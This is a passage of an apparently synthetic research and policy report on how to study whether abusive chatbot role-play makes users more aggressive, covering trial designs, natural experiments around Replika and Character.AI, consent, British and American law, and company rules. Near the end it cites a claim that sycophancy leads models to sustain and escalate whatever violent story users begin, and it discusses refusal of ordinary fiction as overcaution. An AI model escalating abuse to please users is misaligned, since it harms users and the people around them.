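A result that is not statistically significant may only mean that the study was too small. Researchers can address this with equivalence testing, which checks whether the effect is smaller than a limit they set in advance, the smallest effect of interest. They run two tests, one to reject effects above the upper limit and one to reject effects below the lower limit. In practice, they check whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between the limits.

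Suppose the limits are -0.1 and 0.1. An interval from -0.05 to 0.07 would show that any effect is too small to matter by that standard. An interval from 0.00 to 0.12 would not settle the question. A very large trial might produce an interval from 0.02 to 0.08, which would indicate a real effect smaller than the limit.

If the true effect is zero, a trial needs about 1,710 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the effect is smaller than 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. If the true effect is 0.05, the trial needs about 4,950 per group, because the effect is closer to the 0.1 limit.

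The limit should depend on the decision. Under the bell-curve assumptions in the previous section, a d of 0.1 would add about 3 offenders per 1,000 users to the 10 who would offend anyway. Someone who finds that unacceptable should choose a smaller limit, but a limit of 0.05 would require about 6,850 people per group instead of 1,710.

The limit also has to be in the same units as the result. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 adult users of Character.AI and tested whether using chatbots for companionship changes the link between having close friends and well-being. It concluded that any such effect was smaller than its limit of 0.10. But its table gives the effect as 0.07 with a 95 per cent interval from -0.14 to 0.28, well past the limit. The test and the table may use different scales, but a reader can't tell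 from the limit alone what size of effect the test ruled out.

### A trial that lasts weeks

A single session cannot show the effects of months of role-play. The best-known template for a longer trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics.

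Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial had no control group without AI. On average, people became slightly less lonely and socialised less, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the trial lonelier. That comparison was not randomised, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum.

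A smaller trial did include a group without AI. Guingrich and Graziano had 183 people either chat with Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks, and checked time-stamped screenshots to confirm it. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. But with about 78 people per group at the end, the trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.45, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. It also analysed only the 85 per cent who finished, and an analysis of that kind would miss anyone who dropped out after role-play made their life worse. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial of a well-being app, instead analysed everyone in their randomly assigned group, however much they used the app.

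A study's conclusion can depend on what the chatbot is compared with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than journaling or watching YouTube. In another study, texting an AI companion every day helped less than texting a randomly chosen human peer. A trial of abusive role-play therefore needs both a gentle role-play group and a group without AI.

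Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the trial with the most useful methods, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to chatbots with five levels of relationship-seeking, from cold and formal to very warm, for a short conversation every weekday over four weeks. They set the level by adjusting the model's internal activity instead of giving it written instructions. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner, its behaviour barely changed, whereas chatbots with written instructions changed a lot. A trial of role-play would need similar control over severity, because participants will try to steer the scene.

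In their results, attachment was strongest at a moderately warm setting, not the warmest, so a trial that compared only extreme scenes with none could miss an effect that peaks in between. People also found the warmer chatbots more engaging, but that advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 over 20 sessions, so a single session would have overstated it.

The safest trial of abusive role-play would recruit adults who already do it and have a partner, so that nobody would start because of the trial. Researchers would randomly assign them to carry on as usual, switch to role-play without abuse, or replace role-play with word games for eight weeks. Their partners would privately report any insults, threats, monitoring or pressure for sex each week, and again six months later.

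The researchers could reduce the sample by also measuring the outcome before the trial. If scores before and after correlated at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score would cut the 1,570 people needed per group to about 800. Allowing for 15 per cent to drop out raises that to about 940 couples per group.

The main threat to the study is that people told to stop might carry on in secret or use another app. If partners reported better treatment in the groups that stopped, that would be strong evidence that role-play had been sustaining some mistreatment. A precise null result would show that eight weeks without role-play makes little difference, but starting could still be harmful, because a habit learned through role-play might remain after the role-play ends.

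### Changing access at random

Companies routinely show different versions of a product to different users and compare the results. A character platform could do the same with adults. Before a violent scene, a randomly chosen half might see a prompt suggesting a different story, while the other half would see no prompt. The study could then measure how users treat real people through surveys of users and their partners and, if the platform had a forum, through moderators' records of harassment between users.

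A prompt changes the behaviour of only some users, so its average effect on aggression is much harder to detect. Suppose that 30 per cent of users engage in abusive role-play without the prompt and 10 per cent do with it, a shift of 20 percentage points. If role-play raises aggression by d = 0.1 in the people whose use changes, the average difference between the two groups is only 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so an effect one-fifth as large needs 25 times as many people, about 39,200 per group instead of 1,570. To estimate the effect on the people whose use changed, the researchers would divide the average difference by 0.2.

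| Difference to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| d = 0.1 | 1,570 |
| Offence rate of 10% against 13%, in a high-risk group | 1,770 |
| Offence rate of 1% against 1.5% | 7,750 |
| d = 0.1, when a prompt shifts use by 20 points | 39,200 |
| Offence rate of 1% against 1.2% | 42,700 |
| Offence rate of 1% against 1.5%, when a prompt cuts use from 30% to 10% | 171,000 |

All these sample sizes are for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. A university could not recruit most of these samples, but a large platform might have enough users.

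Inviting people to try abusive role-play would work just as well statistically as a prompt that discourages it, but it would expose them to possible harm. A discouraging prompt that mentions abuse might make users think about how they treat their partners, and any improvement would then come from the message rather than from less role-play. A neutral prompt, such as a menu that lists other stories first, should reduce this risk.

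Turning the feature off completely for a random group would change use more than a prompt would, unless people moved to a rival service. The company could learn from a positive result in either design what a particular product change does. A null result would not be very informative unless use had changed substantially.

### Natural experiments

Some changes to chatbot role-play have already happened without researchers arranging them. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could reach sexual content. Replika's owner responded by removing erotic role-play for users worldwide, then restored it on 24 March for those who had signed up before 1 February.

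In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the feature was removed to 141 a day afterwards, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The negative share of posts had not risen in the same weeks of 2022, so a seasonal effect is unlikely. This is good evidence that the removal upset many people who posted. But it is not evidence of how users treated partners, and the feature covered affectionate scenes as well as abusive ones.

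A better study would have used the sign-up date. Someone who joined on 31 January got the feature back in March, unlike someone who joined a day later, though the two were probably very alike. Comparing people on either side of such a cut-off (a regression discontinuity design) comes close to random assignment. The people near this cut-off were new users who had hardly used the feature before it disappeared, so the comparison would mostly show the effect of gaining access. Nobody seems to have surveyed them or their partners at the time, and a survey now would rely on memories from several years ago.

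Since 25 November 2025, Character.AI's rules have barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with characters. Researchers could therefore compare people just below and just above 18, using surveys of dating partners or records of offences. Turning 18 also changes a person's legal status and often their schooling, so the researchers should check whether the gap between the two groups differs from the gap in earlier years, when both could have these conversations.

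Weak enforcement is the biggest problem with this design. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* points out that users can easily sign up with a false age. If the limit reduced use by only 20 percentage points, the sample would have to be 25 times larger, just as it would for a weak prompt. Teenagers may also have moved to other platforms. A fall in dating abuse among teenagers below the age cut-off would support age limits, but no change might only mean that the limit failed to keep them off chatbots.

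Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A sudden closure would have removed millions of people's characters at once, but on 2 December the company announced that a bidder called Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the platform, which will keep operating under its new owner (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The bankruptcy may become a natural experiment if the new owner changes the rules on violent characters. To learn from such a change, researchers should survey users and their partners before it happens. They would also need a comparison group on another platform, since users may already be leaving or writing more cautiously because of the sale.

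### Diaries and donated logs

A diary study compares people with themselves, as the study of online shooters did. Every evening for two months, users and their partners would answer a few questions on separate phones, and the users would donate their chat logs. The researchers could then see whether partners report worse treatment on the day after an abusive role-play scene than on other days.

This design needs far fewer people. If each user had 20 days that followed role-play and 20 that did not, about 80 couples would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation in the daily reports. This calculation assumes that days are independent and that everyone reacts in the same way. Neither assumption is likely to hold, so several hundred couples would be safer.

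Chat logs are worth collecting because people describe their own use poorly. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, only 12 per cent of users chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 93 per cent of those who donated chats had at least one conversation of that kind. About 31 per cent of the donated sessions included "risky and dark roleplay", a category that covers illicit and taboo scenes generally. This is one of the few estimates based on private chats, but only 237 of the 1,131 users donated any, and they may not be typical.

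Letting participants pick excerpts is less reliable still. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, 13 of the 16 participants shared parts of their chats in answer to prompts about key moments, such as something memorable they had done with the chatbot. These excerpts suit a study of how relationships feel, but they can't be used to measure dose or escalation. Long studies also lose people who stop using chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) analysed how relationships with chatbots changed over time among 331 people who completed a follow-up and still used chatbots.

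The main problem with a diary study is that something else could cause both the role-play and the aggression. A quarrel on Monday, for example, might lead a user to role-play a violent scene that night and to shout at someone on Tuesday. Asking users to skip role-play on randomly chosen days would largely solve this, because the skipped days would be unrelated to events like quarrels. Without that step, a link between role-play and aggression would be a reason for concern but wouldn't show that one caused the other. Finding no link would be evidence against day-to-day effects, but not against a slow change over a year.

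### People at known risk

If role-play mainly affects people who are already dangerous, a trial of ordinary users could miss the effect. Researchers could work with men on programmes for domestic abusers, where repeat offences are common enough to study. Detecting the rise from 10 to 13 per cent in the earlier high-risk example would take about 1,770 people per group. Detecting the larger rise, to 19 per cent, would take only about 240 per group.

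No responsible researcher would assign men in treatment for partner abuse to play abusers with a chatbot. But some of these men presumably do so already, and clinicians could help them stop. If there weren't enough places for everyone, researchers could choose at random who got help first. Those still waiting would receive the programme's usual treatment and serve as the comparison group. Researchers would then compare the two groups' partner reports and new police records over a year or more.

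The help might work for reasons unrelated to chatbots, for instance because the men got more time with a clinician. The comparison group should therefore get equal time on another subject, such as sleep or alcohol. A fall in abuse would then justify asking about chatbots in treatment programmes, but it would not show that role-play affects people with no history of violence. A null result would suggest that programmes should use the time for something else.

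Children should not take part in any trial that exposes them to abusive scenes. Evidence about them has to come from studying age limits and other changes that reduce their exposure, or from existing logs.

### Consent, partners and private chats

Participants need to know that they may encounter scenes of violence or coercion, but telling them the hypothesis would distort their behaviour. A reasonable compromise is to describe every type of scene in advance, get consent to all of them, and explain the purpose afterwards. The consent form should also set out what the researchers will do if they learn that somebody is in danger. This may keep the most abusive people out of the study, which is an acceptable drawback.

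Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to end a conversation and alert the researchers, weekly debriefings, and information about human-AI relationships at the end. Participants used the button only for technical problems. Abusive scenes are likely to upset more people, so a trial would also need to screen out anyone they might retraumatise and have a clinician on call. An independent board should be able to stop the trial if partners in one group report more abuse. Stopping the role-play can also hurt participants. When Replika removed erotic role-play, forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

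Partners are the best witnesses but also the people most at risk from taking part, because an abuser who discovers what a partner has told researchers might retaliate. Partners should enrol separately, choose a safe way and time for contact, and be able to leave the study without the user finding out. Researchers should never discuss a partner's answers with the user. Domestic abuse specialists should help plan these safeguards. Even then, partners who live with the most controlling people will often be unable to answer, so the results would probably understate severe abuse.

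Chat logs can contain users' sexual fantasies, their health problems and the names of people who never agreed to be studied. Software on the user's own device could record the length of a scene, its type and the user's role, and send the researchers only that information. Guingrich and Graziano asked for the chats only at the end of their trial, so that participants would write naturally. In a study of abusive role-play, participants should at least know from the start that the researchers will ask for their chats, and that they can refuse and still take part.

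Without such protection, chats can be put up for sale, as Character.AI's were. State attorneys general say the company's archive includes the histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the sale depended on a court order to transfer the chats without asking users again. Researchers should not use the archive without users' consent, and it could not answer the main question anyway, because it does not record how users treated other people.

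Phillips argues in *The Ticker Tape* that companion services already amount to experiments on people without their consent. The argument has some merit, since a company can change millions of people's companions overnight, while a university needs ethical approval to study a hundred people. But an uncontrolled experiment produces little knowledge, which is a reason to add comparison groups and consent rather than relax the rules for researchers.

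Companies also decide who can study their users. Four of the researchers on the OpenAI and MIT trial worked for OpenAI. Such partnerships make large studies possible, but a company with a product to protect should not control the results. A contract could guarantee publication whatever the outcome and have an outside statistician hold the data and run the agreed analysis. It could also let the company check the paper for private information but not change its conclusions.

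### An adversarial collaboration

Researchers who study violent games spent decades reanalysing each other's data. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree try to prevent this by designing a study together and publishing their predictions before it starts. For abusive role-play, the team should include researchers who expect harm, researchers who doubt it, and a statistician both sides trust. People who use role-play and survivors of abuse should help choose the smallest effect of interest, since that is partly a judgement about what harm is tolerable.

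The laboratory trial and the eight-week trial would be the best pair to start with, because the main positions predict different results.

| Position | Laboratory trial | Eight-week trial |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | People who play the abuser treat the stranger worse than people who read the abuser's part, by at least d = 0.1 | Partners report less abuse when users stop or switch to gentler stories |
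| Harm from the story alone | Players and readers behave alike, and worse than people in the rescue scene | Partners report less abuse when users stop or switch to gentler stories |
| Excitement | The abusive scene and the rescue have the same effect, which is gone a week later | No group differs from another by more than 0.1 |
| Relief or substitution | People who act out abuse treat the stranger better than people who get no scene | Partners report more abuse when users stop |
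| Selection only | No group differs from another by more than 0.1 | No group differs from another by more than 0.1 |

Before seeing the data, each side should also write down which result would change its mind and which flaws would lead it to discount the study, such as eight weeks being too short or partners' reports being too unreliable. The plan should specify one main outcome for each trial and one way of scoring it. If the sides cannot agree on an outcome, they could test one from each side, publish both results and increase the sample size to allow for the extra test.

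## How should companies and lawmakers decide before the evidence is in?

Companies and lawmakers can act now to limit abusive role-play that sexualises minors, depicts identifiable real people or involves underage users, because the case for those limits doesn't depend on whether fiction changes adults' behaviour. The evidence on abusive role-play between an adult user and invented adult characters is too weak to justify criminalising it, but it doesn't show that every chatbot design is safe. Until better studies exist, the most defensible policy is to allow this role-play but stop chatbots from making scenes harsher than the user asked for.

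### What the companies' rules allow

In February 2025 OpenAI relaxed its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, to allow written erotica and other sensitive material in appropriate contexts. It called this a move away from "AI paternalism", according to Fortune (2025). It later announced an adult mode for ChatGPT, then shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company wants to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decides. Staff had worried about unhealthy attachments and about minors seeing sexual content, and investors thought the risk was large and the commercial gain small. In September the adult mode still had no launch date and the existing limits on erotic content remained, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar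 opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

Studying the effects first makes sense only if OpenAI decides in advance how large an effect would change its plans. Otherwise, it could treat almost any finding as a reason to launch or to keep waiting. The research OpenAI describes also concerns explicit content and attachment, not abuse, so evidence that affectionate erotica does no harm would not show that coercive scenes are harmless.

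In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to produce erotica, depictions of non-consensual sex or extreme gore, except where a context such as creative writing made it appropriate. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, regroups the guidance around five values. Two of them, minimising harm and supporting human agency, conflict over abusive role-play. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the red lines unchanged. The exception for fiction has therefore probably survived.

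McGlynn and colleagues object to another exception. The Spec told ChatGPT not to engage in gratuitous abuse of individuals "unless explicitly instructed to do so", and they think users could invoke this exception through role-play. The wording is loose, as they say, but without some exception a chatbot could not write a bully's lines in a school play.

Anthropic is stricter about sex than about violence. Its usage policy bars sexually explicit content, including erotic chats, so sexual role-play is not allowed whether or not it involves coercion. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 lists refusing to engage with fiction among the faults of an overcautious model, so a murder story is acceptable in principle.

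xAI and Character.AI put more of the responsibility on users, according to McGlynn and colleagues' review of their policies in early 2026. xAI prohibits stalking and harassment but does not explain how its chatbot, Grok, recognises or blocks requests that could enable them. Character.AI prohibits pornography, grooming and sexual harassment, but McGlynn and colleagues found no public document on what the model itself may do in an abusive scene. They also found that users could choose from categories that included rape and incest.

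Companies that set rules for users also need rules for the model. If a company's only rule is that users must not create abusive content, it can treat every abusive scene as a user's breach, even when the chatbot introduced the violence.

### British law

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires many online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, with penalties of up to 10 per cent of global revenue. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* explains that the Act already covers chatbots that search the web, produce pornography or operate within a social network. But the Act generally does not cover other images and videos that a chatbot creates by itself, and its duties for publishers of pornography do not apply to text-only content. The regulator, Ofcom, acknowledged that it lacked sufficient powers to act against Grok's "nudification" tool,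 which generated fake nude images.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law in April, lets ministers close this gap through regulations. They can extend the Online Safety Act to any internet service that can generate AI content, to reduce the risk from illegal content or from the use of AI to commit certain serious offences. This could bring many more chatbots under the illegal-content duties. It would affect abusive role-play between adults much less, because most written fiction about violence is legal.

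The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates an offence of making or supplying a child sexual abuse image generator, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence covers tools that produce photographs, realistic fakes and other prohibited images of children, so it does not cover a chatbot that writes only text. It did not take effect when the Act became law and needed a separate commencement date.

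The House of Lords had wanted to go further, and in March 2026 it approved an amendment that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, with up to five years in prison. According to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), the offence would have covered content promoting terrorism, violence, or threats to national security or public safety for adult users. For users under 18, it would also have covered pornography and material encouraging suicide, self-injury, eating disorders, serious violence or bullying. The Government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, and the bill became law without the new offence.

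Even if the amendment had passed, its effect on adult role-play would have been uncertain. A scene with a violent character does not necessarily promote violence, any more than a crime novel does. Courts would have had to decide when an enthusiastic villain promotes violence, and companies would probably have refused a lot of ordinary fiction to avoid the risk of prison sentences.

McGlynn and colleagues propose a different offence, dangerous deployment of an AI chatbot, for companies or people who release a dangerous chatbot without taking all reasonable steps to prevent harm. They compare it with dangerous driving, which is a crime even if nobody is hurt. The comparison works well for a companion that encourages suicide, because the danger to the user is plain. Abusive role-play fits it less well, because we know that reckless driving causes crashes, but we don't know that these scenes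 cause abuse. Their summary also gives serious harm to users as its example of danger, while their main worry about simulation is harm to other women and girls.

McGlynn and colleagues argue that existing offences might already apply to some role-plays. Prosecutors could use the Obscene Publications Act against the descriptions that advertise characters. They could also use the offence of sending an obscene or grossly offensive message over a public communications network, which requires neither a recipient nor an intention to harm. McGlynn and colleagues think prosecutions are unlikely, so they call for a review of the criminal law. A review is reasonable, but the communications offence would be a poor model for a new law. Because it doesn't depend on harm, it could apply to a survivor who privately reworks an assault as easily as to someone who enjoys writing one.

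Their other proposals would regulate companies rather than users. They include mandatory risk assessments that cover violence against women, a new Online Safety Commission and a right for individuals to sue chatbot services. Lawmakers could require risk assessments without first proving that role-play causes abuse, because companies might have to collect some of the missing evidence to complete them.

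### American law

Courts in the United States have put the burden of proof on the state. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. California had relied mainly on Craig Anderson's research, which the court said did not prove that the games cause aggression. Because the state carried the risk of uncertainty, "ambiguous proof" was not enough. A ban on violent role-play would face a similar test if courts treat a chatbot's replies as protected speech, which is unsettled. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, to hold that its output was speech.

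States have had more freedom to protect children. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion services to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. In November 2026 Oregon sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered children and misled parents about ChatGPT's safety, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). Oregon and Virginia also sued over sexualised images of children created by Grok. A court can test the claim that OpenAI misled parents by comparing the company's promises with what ChatGPT did, without relying on any theory of media effects.

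### Which cases do not have to wait?

**Sexualised minors.** An image that shows a real child, or comes from a model trained on images of abuse, harms real children regardless of what the viewer does next. Written scenes about invented children have no such victim, and researchers don't yet know whether substitutes of this kind prevent or encourage offending. Companies can still refuse to write them, because a refusal is not a criminal punishment, the possible harm is extreme, and a service cannot be sure that the user is an adult. OpenAI already prohibits any use of its services that sexualises people under 18.

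A user who bases a character on a former partner involves someone who did not agree to it. If the scene reaches the former partner or their employer, it can humiliate or frighten the former partner, whether or not it changed the user. Users can't rely on chats staying private, as the sale of Character.AI's chat archive showed. British law has begun to protect people depicted in images, with a ban on nudification tools and a duty on platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours if they were shared without consent. A rule for text needs exceptions for satire and public events, but a service can refuse sexual or violent scenes about named private individuals and still let users write about abuse in general.

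**Underage users.** Adults may choose to take a risk with their own reading, but companies owe children stronger duties. The UK's Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 lets ministers require services to restrict children's access to particular features, for example through age limits or curfews. In August 2026, OpenAI began enrolling users it identified as under 18 in a separate version of ChatGPT. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this version avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings.

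Promises of this kind need testing. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found the safeguards were not working as promised. Newsroom America describes a separate test in which 41 per cent of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children were harmful, and ChatGPT hardly ever notified a parent when it should have. Those testers tried to provoke failures, mostly about self-harm, eating disorders and poisons, so 41 per cent is not the rate in children's ordinary chats or in role-play. It is still far too high for a company to assume that announcing a safeguard has solved the problem.

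### Options for adult fiction

A company could allow all abusive role-play, which is simple and respects adults' choices, but it would also be accepting whatever the chatbot adds to a scene. Refusing all of it would protect users from a product that might make them worse, but would also block crime fiction, dark romance and survivors' own writing. Companies have several choices in between.

Age checks come first, since a rule for adults does little if children can easily get round it. But age checks also misclassify some users. Suppose 100,000 of a service's million users are minors, and its age-prediction system catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly restricts 5 per cent of adults. It would miss 10,000 minors and restrict 45,000 adults, so a third of the restricted users would be adults. Those adults could appeal by showing identification, but many would hesitate to link their identity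 to a record of their sexual fantasies. A service that checks age should therefore store the proof of age separately from the chats, or delete it.

In a break in character, the chatbot stops playing its part and asks whether the user wants to continue. This would help most when a role-play is turning into harassment, because it gives an uncomfortable user an easy way out. We don't know whether it would reduce aggression. If users learn by rehearsing abuse, a pause every half hour doesn't undo the rehearsal. Frequent interruptions would also annoy users into leaving, so pausing at a sharp change in the scene makes more sense than pausing at fixed intervals.

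Limits on escalation seem the best compromise, because adults would lose almost nothing they had asked for. The chatbot could follow the user's lead but never introduce more severe violence, add sexual content to a violent scene or press a user who hesitates. McGlynn and colleagues argue that sycophancy leads models to sustain whatever story the user begins, including sexual violence, and that training on abusive chats could steer later conversations towards more extreme material. They infer this from how such systems work and have not measured it, but a company would lose little by leaving those chats out of its training data. It could also stop the character from praising abuse outside the story while still allowing villainous behaviour within it.

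Some limits depend on guessing what a user intends. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would become more cautious with information that could be misused when recent chats contain warning signs of violence. According to Rijo, ChatGPT will also be able to end chats that are fixated on violence. A novelist may be fixated on a murder for months, so this rule will produce false alarms of the kind calculated earlier. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) also describes new restrictions on reconstructing past mass attacks, including how the attackers got their weapons. These restrictions apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking. They are easier to apply fairly because nobody has to decide whether the user is dangerous, and they restrict fiction only slightly, since a story rarely needs a working account of a real attack.

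### Do warnings and referrals work?

A warning can interrupt someone without accusing them of a crime, and a referral tells them where to get help. OpenAI announced such warnings in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) for ChatGPT users who try to find child sexual abuse material. The warning explains the consequences and directs the user to help, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI also deletes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, while keeping specialist support available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

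The best evidence on such warnings comes from Pornhub. From February 2021, British users who searched for terms associated with child sexual abuse saw a warning that directed them to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service. In March 2022 the site added a simple chatbot with prewritten answers. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, examined the results up to August 2023. (Joel Scanlan later advised OpenAI on its warnings.)

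| Step | Number | Per 100,000 times the chatbot appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot appeared | About 2.8 million | 100,000 |
| User asked for more information or support | 1,656 | 59 |
| User clicked through to the Stop It Now website | 490 | 18 |
| Calls or chats with the helpline | About 68 | 2 |

The 68 contacts came from 46 people, a tiny share, though a few people seeking help could justify a chatbot that is cheap to run. Some conversations went badly, and Scanlan and colleagues think a chatbot more responsive to what people type would do better.

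Deterrence matters more, because a warning could work on people who never ask for help. Searches for abuse material fell during the project, and most sessions that triggered the warning once did not appear to include another such search. Scanlan and colleagues call this "a clear deterrence effect", which is too strong. They had no data from before the warnings began, so the fall might have started earlier or had another cause. Some people may have searched only once anyway, switched to terms the filter missed or gone to another site. The site turned the chatbot off for four weeks in 2023, which could have been a useful comparison, but it had changed the warning's wording twice in the two months before.

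These results carry over only partly to abusive role-play. Pornhub could tell users that the material they wanted was illegal, which is not true of most fiction about adults. It would also be unfair to lock adults out for a day because they wrote a lawful story. A service could instead offer an optional link to a helpline for people worried about their own behaviour, and another for people whose partners frighten them. Testing different versions on randomly chosen users would show whether the links help, which the Pornhub project could not establish.

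### How the choice depends on the assumptions

Refusing abusive role-play could increase offending if users move to a service with no limits. Suppose that role-play on a mainstream service adds *h* offenders per 1,000 users, that a share *m* of those users would move to an unrestricted service if refused, and that role-play there is *k* times as harmful. Refusal would then lead to *h* × *m* × *k* extra offenders per 1,000 original users instead of *h*, so it reduces offending only if *m* × *k* is less than 1. If the unrestricted service is twice as harmful, refusal increases offending once more than half of the users move.

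Nobody has measured *m* or *k* for abusive role-play. Users do have alternatives. Open-source models are already popular for role-play, and McGlynn and colleagues found that the platform Chub AI suggests domestic abuse as a standard category. But many users may be too attached to a familiar service to move, or not interested enough in abusive scenes to bother.

The table covers an increase of 5 offenders per 1,000 users (the invented figure from the earlier forecast), no effect, and a protective effect.

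| Assumed effect of role-play, per 1,000 users | Benefit to users | Migration | Cost of allowing it until harm is proved | Cost of refusing it until safety is proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra offenders | Enjoyment | Any | None | Users lose a harmless fiction |
| 5 extra offenders | Enjoyment | 20% move to a service that is no worse | 4 offenders whom refusal would have prevented | Users lose the fiction |
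| 5 extra offenders | Enjoyment | 80% move to a service twice as harmful | None, since refusal would be worse | 3 more offenders |
| 4 fewer offenders | Enjoyment and relief | 20% move to a service that is no worse | None | About 3 more offenders |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, so the policy for now depends on who has the burden of proof. If critics must prove harm, companies will allow the role-play, which is a serious mistake if the second row is right. If companies must prove safety, they will refuse it, which is a mistake if any of the other three rows is right. Being wrong in three rows doesn't necessarily make refusal the worse policy, because the rows may not be equally likely and a serious offence matters far more than a lost evening's entertainment.

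Intermediate limits make both mistakes less serious. If limiting escalation halved the harm and only 5 per cent of users left for a service twice as harmful as the original, the number of extra offenders in the second and third rows would fall from 5 to about 3. In the first row, most users would keep the fiction they wanted. The halving is a guess, but a company could test it more easily than it could test a complete refusal.

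The burden of proof should also depend on who is deciding. A government should have to show that a private story does harm before imprisoning someone for it. A company that wants its chatbot to start violent scenes unprompted, or to invite users back to them, should have to show that these features are safe, since users lose little by waiting. Lawmakers who pass restrictions could give them an expiry date and require companies to support independent studies before any renewal.

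### Arguments that do not rest on effects

Some people would have a view on whether to allow abusive role-play even if they knew it had no effect on how users treat others. Supporters of expressive freedom think adults should be able to write and read about terrible things without justifying it to anyone. OpenAI's new Model Spec partly supports this view. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, it warns that a model which privately decides what someone really wants is "risking paternalism or worse". The usual reply is that a company doesn't have to help people write everything they are free to write, and a user whose chatbot refuses can still write without it. That reply is sound for a single company, but it is weaker if a few companies provide the tools that most people write with and all refuse the same subjects.

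Others object to abusive role-play because of what it shows about the user. In 2001 the philosopher Matt McCormick argued that appeals to harm or duty could not explain what seems wrong with enjoying simulated violence, and that an Aristotelian account based on virtue did better. On this view, someone who delights in a character's suffering is cultivating a vice even if they never hurt anyone. But the claim that they are cultivating a vice is a claim about effects, which a study could contradict. If the scene only expresses a trait the user already had, a chatbot's refusal to write it won't improve their character. The objection also has to allow for motive, because an actor who plays a murderer, a survivor who writes her attacker's lines and a man who enjoys the cruelty may produce similar transcripts.

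The gamer's dilemma, which the philosopher Morgan Luck set out in 2009, is a problem for anyone who decides what to allow by harm alone. Most people think it is acceptable to commit murder in a video game but not to sexually abuse a child in one. Yet no real person is killed or abused in either game, and actual murder is at least as bad as actual abuse. Either the two games differ in a morally relevant way, or people should change their minds about one of them. The same question arises for chatbots, since many services allow a fictional killing but refuse a fictional rape.

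Philosophers have suggested several reasons why simulated sexual abuse seems worse than virtual murder. One is that players usually kill to win the game, whereas someone who seeks out simulated sexual abuse more often wants the abuse itself. This explains part of the intuition, but it also implies that killing for pleasure in a game is wrong and that a simulated sexual assault is acceptable if it serves the plot. A rule based on this difference would restrict scenes according to how they treat the abuse instead of banning a theme outright. Alternatively, people may be too accepting of virtual murder.

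Companies and lawmakers could also base their decisions on respect for victims. Stephanie Patridge argued in 2011 that some video game images have a social meaning that players cannot simply set aside, because the images recall injustices that real groups still suffer. Rape and domestic abuse are common enough that many women will have experienced what abusive role-play treats as entertainment. Critics could reply that victims disagree, that some of them write such scenes for their own reasons, and that a private chat has no audience to insult.

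That second reply doesn't apply to a platform that advertises rape as a category, because anyone browsing can see the category. Respect for victims is therefore a better reason for restricting what platforms list and promote than for policing what an adult writes in private. A platform could remove those categories without reading anybody's chats.
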